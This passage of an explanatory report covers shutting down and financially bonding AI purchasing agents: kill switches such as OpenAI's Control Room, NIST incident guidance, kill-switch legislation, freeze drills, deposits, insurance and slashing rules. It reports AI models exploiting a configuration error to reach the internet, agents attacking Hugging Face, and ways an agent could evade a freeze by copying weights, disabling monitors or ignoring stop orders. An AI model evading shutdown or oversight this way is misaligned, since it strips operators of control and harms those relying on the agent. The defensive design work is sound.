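A freeze can also do damage by interrupting a task halfway. Suppose the agent has cancelled Friday's delivery of gloves to buy from a cheaper supplier, and the freeze takes effect before it places the new order. The hospital then gets no gloves on Friday unless a person goes through the unfinished tasks and completes or reverses them.

### OpenAI's Control Room

A developer can cut off an agent's supply of model output. OpenAI's announcement *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a system of the same name that does this across the company's research, and *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains the steps. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, the job's code requests a unique identifier from Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that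 runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a monitoring system or a researcher marks it as terminated in Control Room, and the engine refuses its later requests.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research code is scattered across many projects and changes often, while the engine handles every request in a few uniform ways. The same reasoning favours putting a payment freeze in the payment system instead of asking each Operator to build one into its agent.

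Control Room stops output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay exists because the engines reuse recent permissions instead of requesting a new one each time, and OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay. But the 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. Suppose a payment agent misbehaves for ten minutes before an alarm, and a person takes five more minutes to order a freeze, which then takes 35 seconds. At one payment a minute, the agent makes about sixteen payments. An instant stop would prevent less than one of these, while having the monitor trigger the freeze automatically would prevent about five.

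According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a second model watches the training of every frontier model at OpenAI and can order the company's Control Room system to stop the training.

If Control Room goes down, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers, which engineers call failing closed. The Insider reports that this rule already covered frontier research and that OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. The rule would be harder on a hospital, because a freeze service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and a purchasing agent that fails closed can't order anything during those hours. But if the agent could keep ordering without the service, anyone could escape a freeze by disabling the service. Failing closed is the better choice if a human buyer can place urgent orders, and the hospital needs such a buyer for ordinary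 freezes anyway.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a research process may keep running after Control Room cuts off its access to the model. In a payment agent built the same way, a script the model wrote at 9:50 could still be sending orders at 10:10. A model run outside Control Room would also escape the check, and The Insider reports that OpenAI continually looks for such models. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many stops were false alarms.

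### Tools for companies that use agents

A hospital or an Operator that rents its model can't install Control Room in the developer's engines. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sells a tool that works without the developer's help. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, a company's security team can use the tool to terminate an agent where it runs, keep it from restarting, and cut off its access to that company's network. In the example above, this would stop the agent's process and keep the timer from restarting it.

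A tool that controls only a gateway can refuse the requests that pass through it, but the agent's process keeps running, and any requests it sends directly to a supplier bypass the gateway. CrowdStrike's tool can do more, but it belongs to a product that monitors agents inside an organisation, so it probably can't stop a sub-agent on another company's computers or recall orders from the payment system's queue. The description of what it can do comes from CrowdStrike's own press release.

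Parnes told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than identifying the right one in time and proving afterwards what it did. If 25 hospitals' copies of the purchasing agent shared a login and only one misbehaved, even a tool that terminates processes instantly would stop the wrong copy. Separate credentials for each copy would let the payment system identify the misbehaving one and leave the other 24 working.

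### What official guidance asks for

The American standards agency NIST wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though companies that deploy such agents may use them too. The guide uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because an executive order directed federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

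The guide recommends doing most of the work before an incident. An organisation should build ways to block or terminate agents quickly, decide how to respond to defined scenarios, and automate enforcement. It should also find and restrict the ways an agent could survive a shutdown, particularly by copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or running the model where nobody monitors it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the shutdown policies should also cover failures of the monitors and tampering with them. Otherwise an agent could avoid a freeze by disabling the monitor that would trigger it.

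National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes an incident response in which the organisation automatically shuts down the affected runs, pauses similar agents, revokes the credentials the agent accessed, rebuilds compromised systems, and removes any hidden ways back in. The organisation also preserves the model, the logs and the record of rejected actions as far as the investigation needs them. This is a reason to suspend the purchasing agent's process and save its state instead of deleting it, since the verifier may need the records to decide whether to slash the deposit.

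The guide's definition of a control incident fits payment agents badly. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits set by the agent's operator. Unauthorised financial transactions can qualify, but NIST counts an action as instructed even when the instruction was hidden by an attacker. If the purchasing agent pays a fraudster because of instructions hidden in a web page, the payment doesn't meet the definition, although the payment system has just as much reason to freeze the agent.

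Parnes also criticises the guide for telling organisations to monitor the model, the harness, the host computer and the network, but not identity and tokens. The omission matters for payments because a thief could use the agent's token from another computer while the agent looked normal. The guide does include credential management in its preparations and revocation in its response, so the gap is mainly in detection.

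CISA returned to the subject in December 2026, after reporting AI-driven intrusions in government and critical infrastructure, and urged tighter access controls and advance authorisation (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

Fast containment can disrupt unaffected services. Saul recommends a decision tree that shows what responders can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. For the hospital, one branch might revoke the purchasing agent's payment token but leave its access to stock levels, so that the human buyer can still see what is running out. A branch for stolen administrator credentials might cut off everything, since the harm from waiting could exceed the disruption of a day's manual purchasing.

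### Laws that would require a shutdown mechanism

In the United States, the main proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which it later called a "warning shot". According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

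Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned a company offering them to others at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

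As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it to pass before the current Congress ended in January, when he was due to join the leadership of the new Democratic majority.

The firm that runs the purchasing agent is far too small for the bill to cover, but the bill might cover the company that supplies the agent's model. An order to shut down that model would also stop every compliant agent built on it. The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others.

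Becker's condition for deterrence suggests that the fines would deter less as a system's revenue rises. Even the lower maximum fine exceeds the daily revenue of a system that earns $500 million a year, which is about $1.4 million. A system that earns $50 billion a year brings in $137 million a day, and the higher fine would take only about a seventh of that. The largest companies could afford to defy an order for weeks if the fine were the only consequence.

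Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require providers to let the people overseeing such a system halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. The purchasing agent may not count as high-risk, but any freeze should leave the system in a safe state. For example, the agent should not stop after cancelling one glove order but before placing the next.

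### Mandatory shutdown powers or narrower permissions

According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu argues for a mandate on the grounds that AI companies have no legal obligation to keep a way to shut down their own systems, even as those systems begin to carry out transactions and may resist human intervention. Several AI safety groups support the bill, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* (2026).

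Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a power fast enough to deal with a cyber intrusion, and more likely to misuse it or create new problems. He also expects companies to do the minimum the law requires instead of competing to be safer.

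Thierer's point about speed is a strong objection to relying on government orders. If a company took the full 15 days to report an incident, an agent making one payment a minute could make 21,600 payments before the department heard about it. The objection is much weaker against the duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism, because a company with a working mechanism can act within seconds and needs no order. But his worry about minimum standards applies to that duty, especially if a company could satisfy it with an untested mechanism. OpenAI built Control Room without any such duty, although it announced the system only after two incidents had led it to pause training.

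The alternative is to give agents so little access that a shutdown is rarely necessary. NIST's first practice limits an agent to the systems and tools it needs, preferably on computers that the organisation uses once and discards, with a strict list of permitted network connections. Access limits, such as the payment system's refusal of off-list payments, have the advantage of working before anybody detects a problem.

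But permissions contain mistakes, and NIST tells organisations to expect agents to find and exploit these mistakes frequently. The Insider reports that in September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring model detected this, and OpenAI disconnected its models from the internet before resuming training on 1 October. A designer with a small budget should probably fund permissions first, because they prevent losses that a freeze can only limit, and then build a freeze for the cases that permissions miss.

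### Testing a freeze with a drill

Homeland Security News Wire recommends a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer reach its systems. It advises running the drill while the agents are working as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together. It also advises giving agents no system access until the organisation is sure they will obey an order to stop.

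A drill for the purchasing agent could use a copy of the payment system with invented merchants and no real money. The agent works with two sub-agents and a standby copy, and twenty orders wait in the queue. One sub-agent is a program that the testers wrote to ignore the order to stop, try spare tokens, and ask the other agents to finish its work. NIST also suggests using AI systems to attack the controls, but only where their actions couldn't harm critical systems, which rules out the hospital's live accounts.

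At a random moment, a tester orders the freeze. The testers then watch for longer than the longest-lived token lasts.

| What the testers check | What counts as passing |
|---|---|
| Model output | None after the deadline, for example 35 seconds |
| Credentials | The payment system refuses every token, including the sub-agents' tokens when a tester tries them from another computer |
| Queue | None of the waiting orders goes out after the deadline |
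| Sub-agents and copies | None acts, and every attempt to restart the agent fails |
| Payments already sent | Staff have a complete list within ten minutes, with a person responsible for each |
| Other services | Other hospitals' agents keep working, and the human buyer can place an urgent order |
| Evidence | The logs cover every action before and after the order |

A single payment after the deadline means the freeze failed, even if the agent reported that it had stopped. The ten minutes for the list is an example, and the right figure depends on how soon payments become impossible to cancel.

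As with the trial orders after a freeze, one successful drill proves little. A freeze that fails one time in ten would pass ten drills in a row 35% of the time, but thirty only 4% of the time. Thirty drills are practical if software runs most of them. Testers should vary the conditions, switching off the monitor or the freeze service in some drills and giving the order at night in others, when the person with authority to approve it is asleep. After a real incident, the Operator can replay the agent's recorded actions to check that the repaired controls would have caught them, which the NIST guide also recommends before a restart.

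The testers also need a comparison run in which nobody orders a freeze. Without it, they can't tell whether payments stopped because of the freeze or because the agents had finished their work just before the order.

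## Deciding how large a deposit must be

Even a freeze that passes every drill can't recover money that has already reached the wrong merchant. The hospital has a claim on the Operator's $5,000 deposit for that loss, but whether $5,000 is enough depends on the deposit's purpose. The deposit has to be large compared with what the Operator gains from a violation if it is meant to deter the Operator, and it has to match the hospital's loss if it is meant to compensate the hospital.

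### Deterrence and compensation

If a violation forfeits a share s of the deposit D, the penalty in Becker's condition is s × D. The deposit therefore deters an Operator with gain G and probability p of paying when

D ≥ G / (p × s)

It covers the victim's loss, L, when

D ≥ L / s

If a violation forfeits the whole deposit, s is 1 and the second amount is simply the loss.

Suppose that s is 1 and that the Operator of the purchasing agent pays for 20% of the agent's violations. In one case, a merchant gives the Operator $1,500 to have the agent order from it, and the hospital overpays by $4,000. In another, the Operator saves $500 by skipping the tests on an update. The untested update has a 10% chance of causing the agent to order the wrong supplies, which would cost the hospital $60,000 in cancelled operations. The Operator therefore has a 2% chance of paying a penalty, because the update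 has a 10% chance of failing and a failure has a 20% chance of being penalized.

| | Kickback | Skipped tests |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's gain | $1,500 | $500 |
| Chance that the Operator pays | 20% | 2% |
| Deposit needed to deter | $7,500 | $25,000 |
| Deposit needed to compensate | $4,000 | $60,000 |
| Deposit needed for both | $7,500 | $60,000 |

The $5,000 deposit would cover the hospital's loss from the kickback but wouldn't deter it. For the skipped tests, it would neither cover the loss nor deter the violation. Deterring theft usually takes a larger deposit than compensating the victim, because a thief gains about as much as the victim loses and often goes unpunished. The reverse is usually true of carelessness, because a small saving can lead to a large loss. Even a $60,000 deposit would not compensate a hospital that fails to discover or prove the violation.

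Both amounts grow with the number of violations before somebody stops the agent. If the Operator takes the kickback on three orders before the breaker trips, and its chance of having to pay stays at 20%, the deposit needed to deter it rises to $22,500. A faster breaker therefore allows a smaller deposit. Losses can also spread across clients. If the faulty update reaches all 25 hospitals that use the agent, compensating them would take $1.5 million. A reserve large enough for one payout, the minimum in Verifiable Agent Insurance, might cover only the first hospital to file.

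### AgentCity's calculation

The appendix to *AgentCity* calculates a deterrent deposit by multiplying the value of a job by the fraction an agent could steal by subverting one task, then dividing by p × s. For a $100,000 job, with p at 0.805 and s at 0.33, the deposit is $376,259 if a single task gives access to the full amount, $94,065 if it exposes a quarter of the value, and $28,219 if it exposes 7.5%.

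The paper recommends tripling these amounts to allow for errors in p and for attackers who don't know exactly how much is at stake. That raises the deposit for the riskiest task from $376,000 to about $1.13 million. The formula and the tables show that the $376,000 doesn't include the threefold margin, although one passage says it does.

These are modelled figures, and most of the inputs are assumptions. The designer chooses the value of s. If a violation forfeited the whole deposit, a deposit of about $124,000 would deter as well as one of $376,259 does when a violation forfeits a third.

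The value of p comes from a model of how *AgentCity* verifies work. Three agents carry out a valuable task independently, and the system accepts a result if two of them agree. The model gives each agent a 12% chance of being willing to collude, and each honest agent a 50% chance of noticing a subtle manipulation. All three are honest in 68% of cases, and the chance that at least one notices is then 87.5%. There is one colluder in another 28% of cases, and the chance that at least one of the two honest agents notices is 75%. With two or three colluders, the chance of detection is zero because they control the vote. Weighting these chances by how often each case occurs gives a p of 0.805.

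The 12% figure is hard to defend. The calculation first assumes that 90% of agents in an open market would cheat, then lowers this to 12% because each agent has deposited about $2.50 to register. Yet the paper says that $2.50 hardly deters an attacker with a valuable target. If 90% of agents were still willing to cheat, p would fall to about 0.02, and the deposit would have to exceed $14 million.

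The model also counts a manipulation as caught when a single honest agent notices it, although the other two could outvote that agent. If two have to notice, p falls to 0.41 and the deposit rises to about $738,000. The deposit also rises if all the honest agents make identical mistakes, perhaps because they run on the same model. The paper's own estimate for that case is $631,145. Using five agents for each task instead of three lowers the deposit to $324,293 but costs 1.67 times as much to run.

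Some violations, such as wasting a client's computing budget without changing the result, escape every check in the model. No deposit deters these, because the probability of detection, p, is zero.

A deposit large enough to deter misbehavior may still be too small to cover the loss it causes. A third of $376,259 is about $125,000. *AgentCity* sends half of any slashed money to its treasury and half to an insurance pool, so the pool would receive about $63,000 after a $100,000 loss.

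### The cost of locking up money

An honest Operator gets its deposit back, so its cost is the return the money could have earned elsewhere. *AgentCity* puts this at $52 for a one-day job at a 5% annual return, and $103 at 10%. With the threefold margin, the costs are about $155 and $309. By comparison, running the model costs roughly $0.10 to $1 per task.

Those figures assume the money comes back after a day. If the deposit has to stay in place for thirty days so that clients can file claims, the $103 becomes about $3,100. An Operator that takes on ten such jobs at once needs ten deposits.

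The burden is heavier for small firms because they usually pay more to borrow. Suppose a job earns $150 after running costs. A large company that can borrow at 5% pays $52 to fund a $376,259 deposit for a day and makes a profit. A two-person firm that borrows at 20% pays $206 and loses money, even if its agent is more reliable. *AgentCity* acknowledges that deposits on this scale could concentrate work among well-funded incumbents.

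A deposit can defeat its own purpose if holding it costs more than the fee for honest work. If an agent earns $1 on an order and the deposit costs $1.20 to hold, honest work loses 20 cents per order, and only an Operator with some other source of profit has a reason to stay. Gatta and colleagues model only cases where the cost is below the fee. They find that a larger stake doesn't widen the range of conditions in which cheating pays, but warn that this may no longer hold if the cost exceeds the fee, and leave that case for future work.

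*AgentCity* suggests that small Operators could pool their stakes, as people do for Ethereum validators through services such as Lido and Rocket Pool. But pooling also divides the penalty among the members. If 100 equal members share the $376,259 deposit and one is caught stealing $100,000, the pool loses about $125,000, of which that member's share is $1,254. Given an 80.5% chance of being caught, the member's expected loss is about $1,010.

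The pool could take the offender's own contribution first, but this would deter the theft only if the contribution were as large as the deposit the member couldn't afford. A pool can therefore help compensate victims, but it deters members only if it also screens them, watches them and expels cheats.

Reducing what an agent can steal is often cheaper than requiring a large deposit. If the client releases $10,000 at a time and checks the results before releasing more, the same formula gives a deposit of $37,626 instead of $376,259.

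### Harm larger than the Operator's assets

People who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in a 1986 article and called it the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a firm has $50,000 in assets and a fault in its agent could cause $1 million of harm. For $5,000, the firm could run tests that reduce the chance of the fault from 2% to 1%. The tests would prevent $10,000 of harm on average, so they are worth doing. But the firm can't lose more than $50,000, so the tests would save it only $500 on average, and it skips them.

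A $50,000 deposit wouldn't change this decision. It would only stop the owners from moving the money out of the firm before a victim could claim it. The tests would pay for themselves only if the firm had at least $500,000 at risk. Requiring that much would shut out the firm, along with equally poor firms that would have run the tests anyway, but a market that requires less accepts Operators with too little to lose.

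Deposits have fallen short in the United States mining industry. Companies that mine metals on federal land have to guarantee the cost of restoring it. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported on 48 operations that had closed without restoring the land. For the 43 operations with available figures, the estimated cost was $136 million, but the guarantees covered only $69 million. Some operators had provided no guarantee, some guarantees were smaller than the latest cost estimates, and some guarantors had gone bankrupt. Deposits for agents could fail for the same reasons. A deposit that was adequate when the purchasing agent served one hospital will be too small once the agent serves 25, unless somebody recalculates the amount.

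*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that agents with no human sponsor and no starting assets stake their reputation, so that a default damages their record instead of costing them money. An agent that wants future work then has something to lose, but the victim of a default receives no compensation.

### Insurance, surety bonds and liability law

Other trades with large potential losses seldom rely on the provider's own money alone. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists some alternatives: building contractors supply performance bonds, doctors carry liability insurance, and securities traders post margin with a clearing house. These arrangements differ in who judges the risk and in what happens when the responsible party runs out of money.

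| Arrangement | Who prices the risk | Who pays when the Operator cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Whoever sets the amount, usually the marketplace | Nobody, once the deposit is gone |
| Liability law | A court, after the harm | Nobody, so the victim bears the rest |
| Liability insurance | An insurer, in advance | The insurer, up to the policy limit |
| Surety bond | A bank or insurer, in advance | The bank or insurer, which then seeks repayment from the Operator |

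Insurance is usually cheaper than a deposit for covering large, rare losses. In the case of the skipped tests, a $25,000 deposit was enough to deter the Operator, but compensating the hospital took $60,000. Locking up the other $35,000 at 10% a year would cost the Operator $3,500 annually. If the chance of such a claim is 1% a year, an insurer covering that $35,000 expects to pay out $350 a year, and could charge double that and still be much cheaper than the deposit. When claims are more frequent, the advantage disappears, because at a 10% chance the expected payout alone is $3,500.

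But insurance weakens deterrence, because the insured Operator no longer bears the loss. Policies also often exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so the hospital might recover nothing after a kickback. This is a good reason to combine a deposit large enough to deter the Operator with insurance for losses above it.

The 1% is hard to estimate. An insurer of doctors has decades of claims data, whereas an agent's failure rate can change with every update to its model. Hua, Peng and colleagues consider this the main obstacle. An underwriter (the party that takes on a risk for a fee) burdens reliable Operators if it overestimates the risk, and goes bankrupt if it underestimates it. Agents also share models, so one fault could produce claims from many Operators in the same week.

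### The Agentic Risk Standard

Hua, Peng and colleagues propose a set of payment rules, the Agentic Risk Standard, that combines deposits with underwriting. The rules depend on whether the client has to hand over money before it can check the result. If an agent only writes a report, the client's fee stays in escrow until an evaluator approves the work. If the agent handles the client's own funds, an underwriter can also offer to insure them.

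In the paper's example, a client wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars and agrees to a $2 fee. The underwriter charges the client a $0.20 premium and requires the Operator to deposit $1. If the job fails in a way the policy covers, the Operator can lose the deposit, and the underwriter repays the client up to a limit. If the Operator refuses to post the deposit, the client can still go ahead without cover.

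A simulation tested how such a market might behave. The underwriter estimates the probability q that a job involving an amount M will fail, then sets

deposit = M / (1 + e^(−k(q − m)))

premium = q × (M − deposit) × (1 + λ)

Here m is the risk at which the deposit equals half of M, k determines how sharply the deposit rises around that point, and λ is the underwriter's margin. With m at 0.2, k at 10 and no margin, a $1,000 job with a 10% chance of failure requires a deposit of $269 and a premium of $73, which the client pays. At a 30% chance of failure, the deposit rises to $731 but the premium rises only to $81, because the Operator carries most of the extra risk itself.

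The researchers simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. Clients bought cover when they expected to lose more than the premium. The probability that an Operator would post a deposit fell from 90% for a negligible deposit to 10% for the full amount. When an Operator refused, half the clients went ahead without cover.

With accurate risk estimates and no margin in the premium, clients chose cover for 45% of jobs and their average losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter finished with a balance of −1,412. When the premium was doubled, clients covered only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. The underwriter's final balance was highest, at 9,431, with a 60% margin. Hua, Peng and colleagues conclude that an underwriter needs a margin to survive. That is sensible, but under their formula a premium without a margin breaks even on average, so the deficit in this run was bad luck.

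Clients appeared safest when the underwriter did worst, which was when it recognised none of the true risk. Premiums were then so low that take-up reached 82%, and clients' losses fell by as much as 91% while the underwriter's balance fell to −67,483. But the simulation treats every covered loss as repaid, even when the underwriter is deep in debt. A real underwriter would have stopped paying, and much of the 91% reduction would have disappeared.

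Larger deposits seem to have raised take-up, probably by making premiums cheaper, although the paper attributes low take-up to heavy deposits. Take-up was highest, at 30%, with m at 0.15 and k at 5, where the formula sets the deposit for an average job at half the amount. It was lowest, at 11%, with m at 0.35 and k at 50, where the deposit for the same job would be almost nothing.

When the researchers varied the margin, deposits prevented roughly 15% to 20% of failures because some risky jobs never went ahead. Each Operator's failure rate was fixed, so the simulation can't show whether a deposit makes anyone more careful. Hua, Peng and colleagues also say they didn't calibrate the simulation to real failure rates. Three of them work for t54.ai, which publishes the standard's code, or for Virtuals, which runs a related payment protocol, so those three have a commercial interest in the idea.

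### When a bond becomes a price

In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) use a bond to limit an Operator's liability. People affected by an agent vote on whether it may run, and the Operator posts a bond that it loses if a verifier confirms harm. The Operator's liability is capped at the bond while the agent stays within its authorised limits, and is uncapped otherwise. The cap gives companies a reason to accept outside control over their agents. The designer chooses the size of the bond, which also signals to voters how confident the Operator is.

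The obvious objection to a capped bond is that an Operator can budget for losing it and treat the loss as a business expense. Suppose an Operator would earn $50,000 from running an agent that has a 15% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $150,000, so the agent shouldn't run. But with a $100,000 bond, the Operator expects to forfeit only $15,000, so it makes an average profit of $35,000 by running the agent.

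One reply is that a price does no damage if it is high enough. With a $1 million bond and a reliable verifier, the same Operator would expect to lose $150,000 and would leave the agent switched off. The scheme also has limits that an Operator can't pay to avoid. Voters can withdraw their authorisation, a safety ceiling restricts the agent's computing power regardless of support, and catastrophic or irreversible harm is outside the scheme's scope. An Operator that deliberately breaks the authorised limits also loses the cap.

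This only partly answers the objection. Hardware can confirm which model ran, how much computing it used and whether it kept to approved tools, but not whether the agent used those tools well. A purchasing agent that overpays an approved merchant in return for a kickback could stay within its limits, and the cap would protect its Operator. Uncapped liability is also a weak threat to a firm with few assets, because the firm can't pay more than it owns.

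Chandra and colleagues would pay the forfeited bond only to injured people who had contributed money to stop the agent. A hospital harmed by trusting the agent would receive nothing if it had not contributed. A designer who borrows the cap should drop this rule and base the bond on the largest loss the agent could cause within its limits.

### What agent services require today

In most current services, according to Hua, Peng and colleagues, the client pays the fee in advance and bears the loss if the agent fails. Among the payment protocols they describe, Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent record what the client authorised, and x402 carries the payment, but none of these three includes a deposit from the Operator. The Agent Commerce Protocol from Virtuals does make payment depend on an evaluation of the work, and ERC-8183 would too. But withholding a $2 fee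 won't deter an Operator that can steal the $10 it was hired to exchange.

*AgentCity* sets small deposits for its prototype, about $2.50 to register an agent and between $0.38 and $5 per task, depending on the risk. By the paper's formula, the $0.38 deposit deters only violations worth less than ten cents. The paper describes these amounts as test settings and says anyone handling real money must recalculate them.

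A hospital that wants better protection can negotiate a deposit or proof of insurance in its contract with the Operator. It can also accept the deposit on offer and limit the agent's spending to suit it. If there is a 20% chance that the Operator pays, a $5,000 deposit deters violations worth up to $1,000 and covers losses up to $5,000. The hospital could let the agent spend $1,000 before a buyer checks its orders, and raise that limit only if the Operator adds to the deposit.

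## Writing the rule for forfeiting a deposit

Suppose the hospital and the Operator agree on a deposit of $25,000, the amount needed to deter skipped tests. They still have to write down which faults put the money at risk, how much each fault costs, how long the money stays locked after the agent stops work, and who receives any forfeited money. Ethereum has the best-documented rule of this kind. Its validators, who confirm transactions, each deposit at least 32 ETH (Ethereum's currency), and the protocol slashes them automatically.

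### Which faults the rule covers

Ethereum slashes validators only for contradicting themselves. Eth2 Book's *Slashing* lists the offences, which amount to proposing two different blocks of transactions for the same position in the chain or casting conflicting votes. Going offline costs a validator a little money but does not lead to slashing.

The rule ignores intent. Someone who runs the same validator keys on two computers, in case one breaks down, can accidentally cast contradictory votes and lose money just as an attacker would. In *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks*, Alston, Bugge and Lehr (2025) surveyed the rules of the largest such networks. They think a test of intent could make penalties less effective, partly because real attackers hide their motives.

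An Operator can also contradict itself, for instance by signing one version of the payment log for the hospital and another for the verifier. Anyone who holds both can prove the fault. But an agent usually does harm through a single bad action, which leaves no signed contradiction.

Some proposals for agents ignore this difference. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (Borjigin, Zhou and He, 2025) draws on a scheme that automatically slashes an agent's stake for unethical behaviour such as fraud. Deciding whether behaviour is unethical takes judgement, so only the forfeiture would be automatic. A better clause names the act and the record that proves it, such as an off-list payment shown in the payment system's signed record.

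A network called Q offers a compromise for faults that need judgement. Its constitution sets the conditions for a penalty in advance. But each slashing is proposed, and its size chosen, by people who applied for the role, often under their real names. Alston and colleagues found that such discretion is rare, so there is little evidence about how well it works.

### What Ethereum takes

Ethereum's current penalties date from the 2025 Pectra upgrade, and *Electra* specifies them in code. A slashed validator immediately loses 1/4096 of its balance, or about 0.008 ETH out of 32. Before Pectra, it lost 1/32, or 1 ETH.

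The upgrade also let a single validator hold up to 2,048 ETH. At the old rate, a validator of that size would have lost 64 ETH for one mistake. In *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, mike and barnabé (2023) warned that this risk would discourage owners from merging small validators into large ones, which Ethereum's developers wanted them to do. The largest validators now lose 0.5 ETH at this stage.

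The validator's remaining stake stays locked for about 36 days. During this time the network charges it for missing votes, which costs about 0.05 ETH according to Figment's *Beyond the Basics*. Halfway through, the network applies a correlation penalty, which depends on how much other stake it slashed from 18 days before the offence to 18 days after. If B is the validator's balance, S the total stake slashed in that period and T all the active stake, then

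penalty = min(B, 3 × B × S / T)

A lone offender with 32 ETH loses almost nothing, just 0.00009 ETH according to Chorus One's *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade*. If the network slashes a third of all stake, every offender loses its entire stake. The reasoning is that one malfunctioning validator can't endanger the network, whereas contradictory votes from a third of the stake could be an attempt to rewrite settled transactions.

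mike and barnabé suggested a gentler formula that squares the slashed share, so that the penalty is 9 × B × (S/T)². Ethereum kept the original one.

| Share of all stake slashed | Loss under Ethereum's formula | Loss under the squared formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.09% |
| 5% | 15% | 2.25% |
| 10% | 30% | 9% |
| 20% | 60% | 36% |
| One third | 100% | 100% |

Most other networks take a fixed share. Of the 75 networks in Alston and colleagues' survey that take a percentage for signing contradictory blocks, 63 take between 4% and 6%. This is weak evidence that 5% is the right amount, because many of these networks were built with the same software toolkit, Cosmos, and may have kept its settings. The penalty is worth about a dollar or less on a fifth of networks, and $375,600 on the network where it is highest.

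### Who gets slashed

According to Eth2 Book, all but one of the slashings whose cause is known happened because people mistakenly ran the same keys on two machines. In the other case, a validator attacked a service that delivers blocks.

On 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed a single validator and, about an hour and a half later, a cluster of 39. All of them used SSV, a system that spreads a validator's work across several operators. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) traced both incidents to keys used outside its system. SSV had an interest in clearing its software, but EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) also blamed operator error. The 39 validators belonged to Ankr, a staking company. Unlock Blockchain reports that Ankr caused their slashing during routine maintenance, and that another company, Allnodes, accidentally duplicated validators while moving them.

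Unlock Blockchain reports a loss of about 0.3 ETH ($1,300) per validator. That seems too high, because with about 1.07 million active validators, the three penalties add up to roughly 0.06 ETH for a validator with 32 ETH. The outlet also calls this one of Ethereum's largest coordinated slashings since 2022, although it involved less than 0.004% of validators. The correlation penalty has therefore had hardly any effect so far, and nobody knows how well it would work in a real attack.

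Slashing seems to have made owners more careful. Alston and colleagues report that staking companies have built systems to prevent accidental contradictions, and that some advertise never having been slashed. However, they could not test whether larger penalties lead to fewer violations with the available records.

### How long the deposit stays locked

If an Operator can withdraw its deposit the day after its agent stops work, it can cheat on the last day and leave before anybody files a claim. But a deposit locked for years has little influence on the Operator's behavior either. Alston and colleagues point out that money due back in the distant future is worth so little today that the Operator will treat the deposit as an entry fee, paid regardless of how it behaves.

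The lock should last long enough for a victim to notice the violation and prove it. If the hospital checks its accounts monthly, it may take 31 days to find an off-list payment. Adding seven days to file a claim, three for the Operator to produce its records and four for a vote makes the lock 45 days. At 10% annual interest, locking up $25,000 for that long costs the Operator about $308. If a claim is still open on the last day, the lock should be extended, but only for the amount in dispute.

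The 45 days should run from the agent's last action. On the Aptos network, the wait depends on how many days remain in a 14-day cycle, so a validator that asks to leave near the end of a cycle gets its money back almost immediately. Across the networks in the survey, waits range from nothing to 28 days. Ethereum makes slashed validators wait 36 days, partly so that it can count later offences for the correlation penalty, although Eth2 Book notes that half that time would be enough.

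The rule should also forbid the Operator from selling its claim to the deposit. Some blockchain services give people a tradable token in exchange for their locked stake. An Operator that sold such a token before cheating would keep the proceeds, and the buyer would bear the penalty.

### Who receives the money

The choice of recipient affects who looks for violations and who gains from inventing them.

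| Recipient | Reason to report a real violation | Reason to make a false accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Strong, if the payout exceeds the cost of a claim | Strong, if the payout also exceeds the loss |
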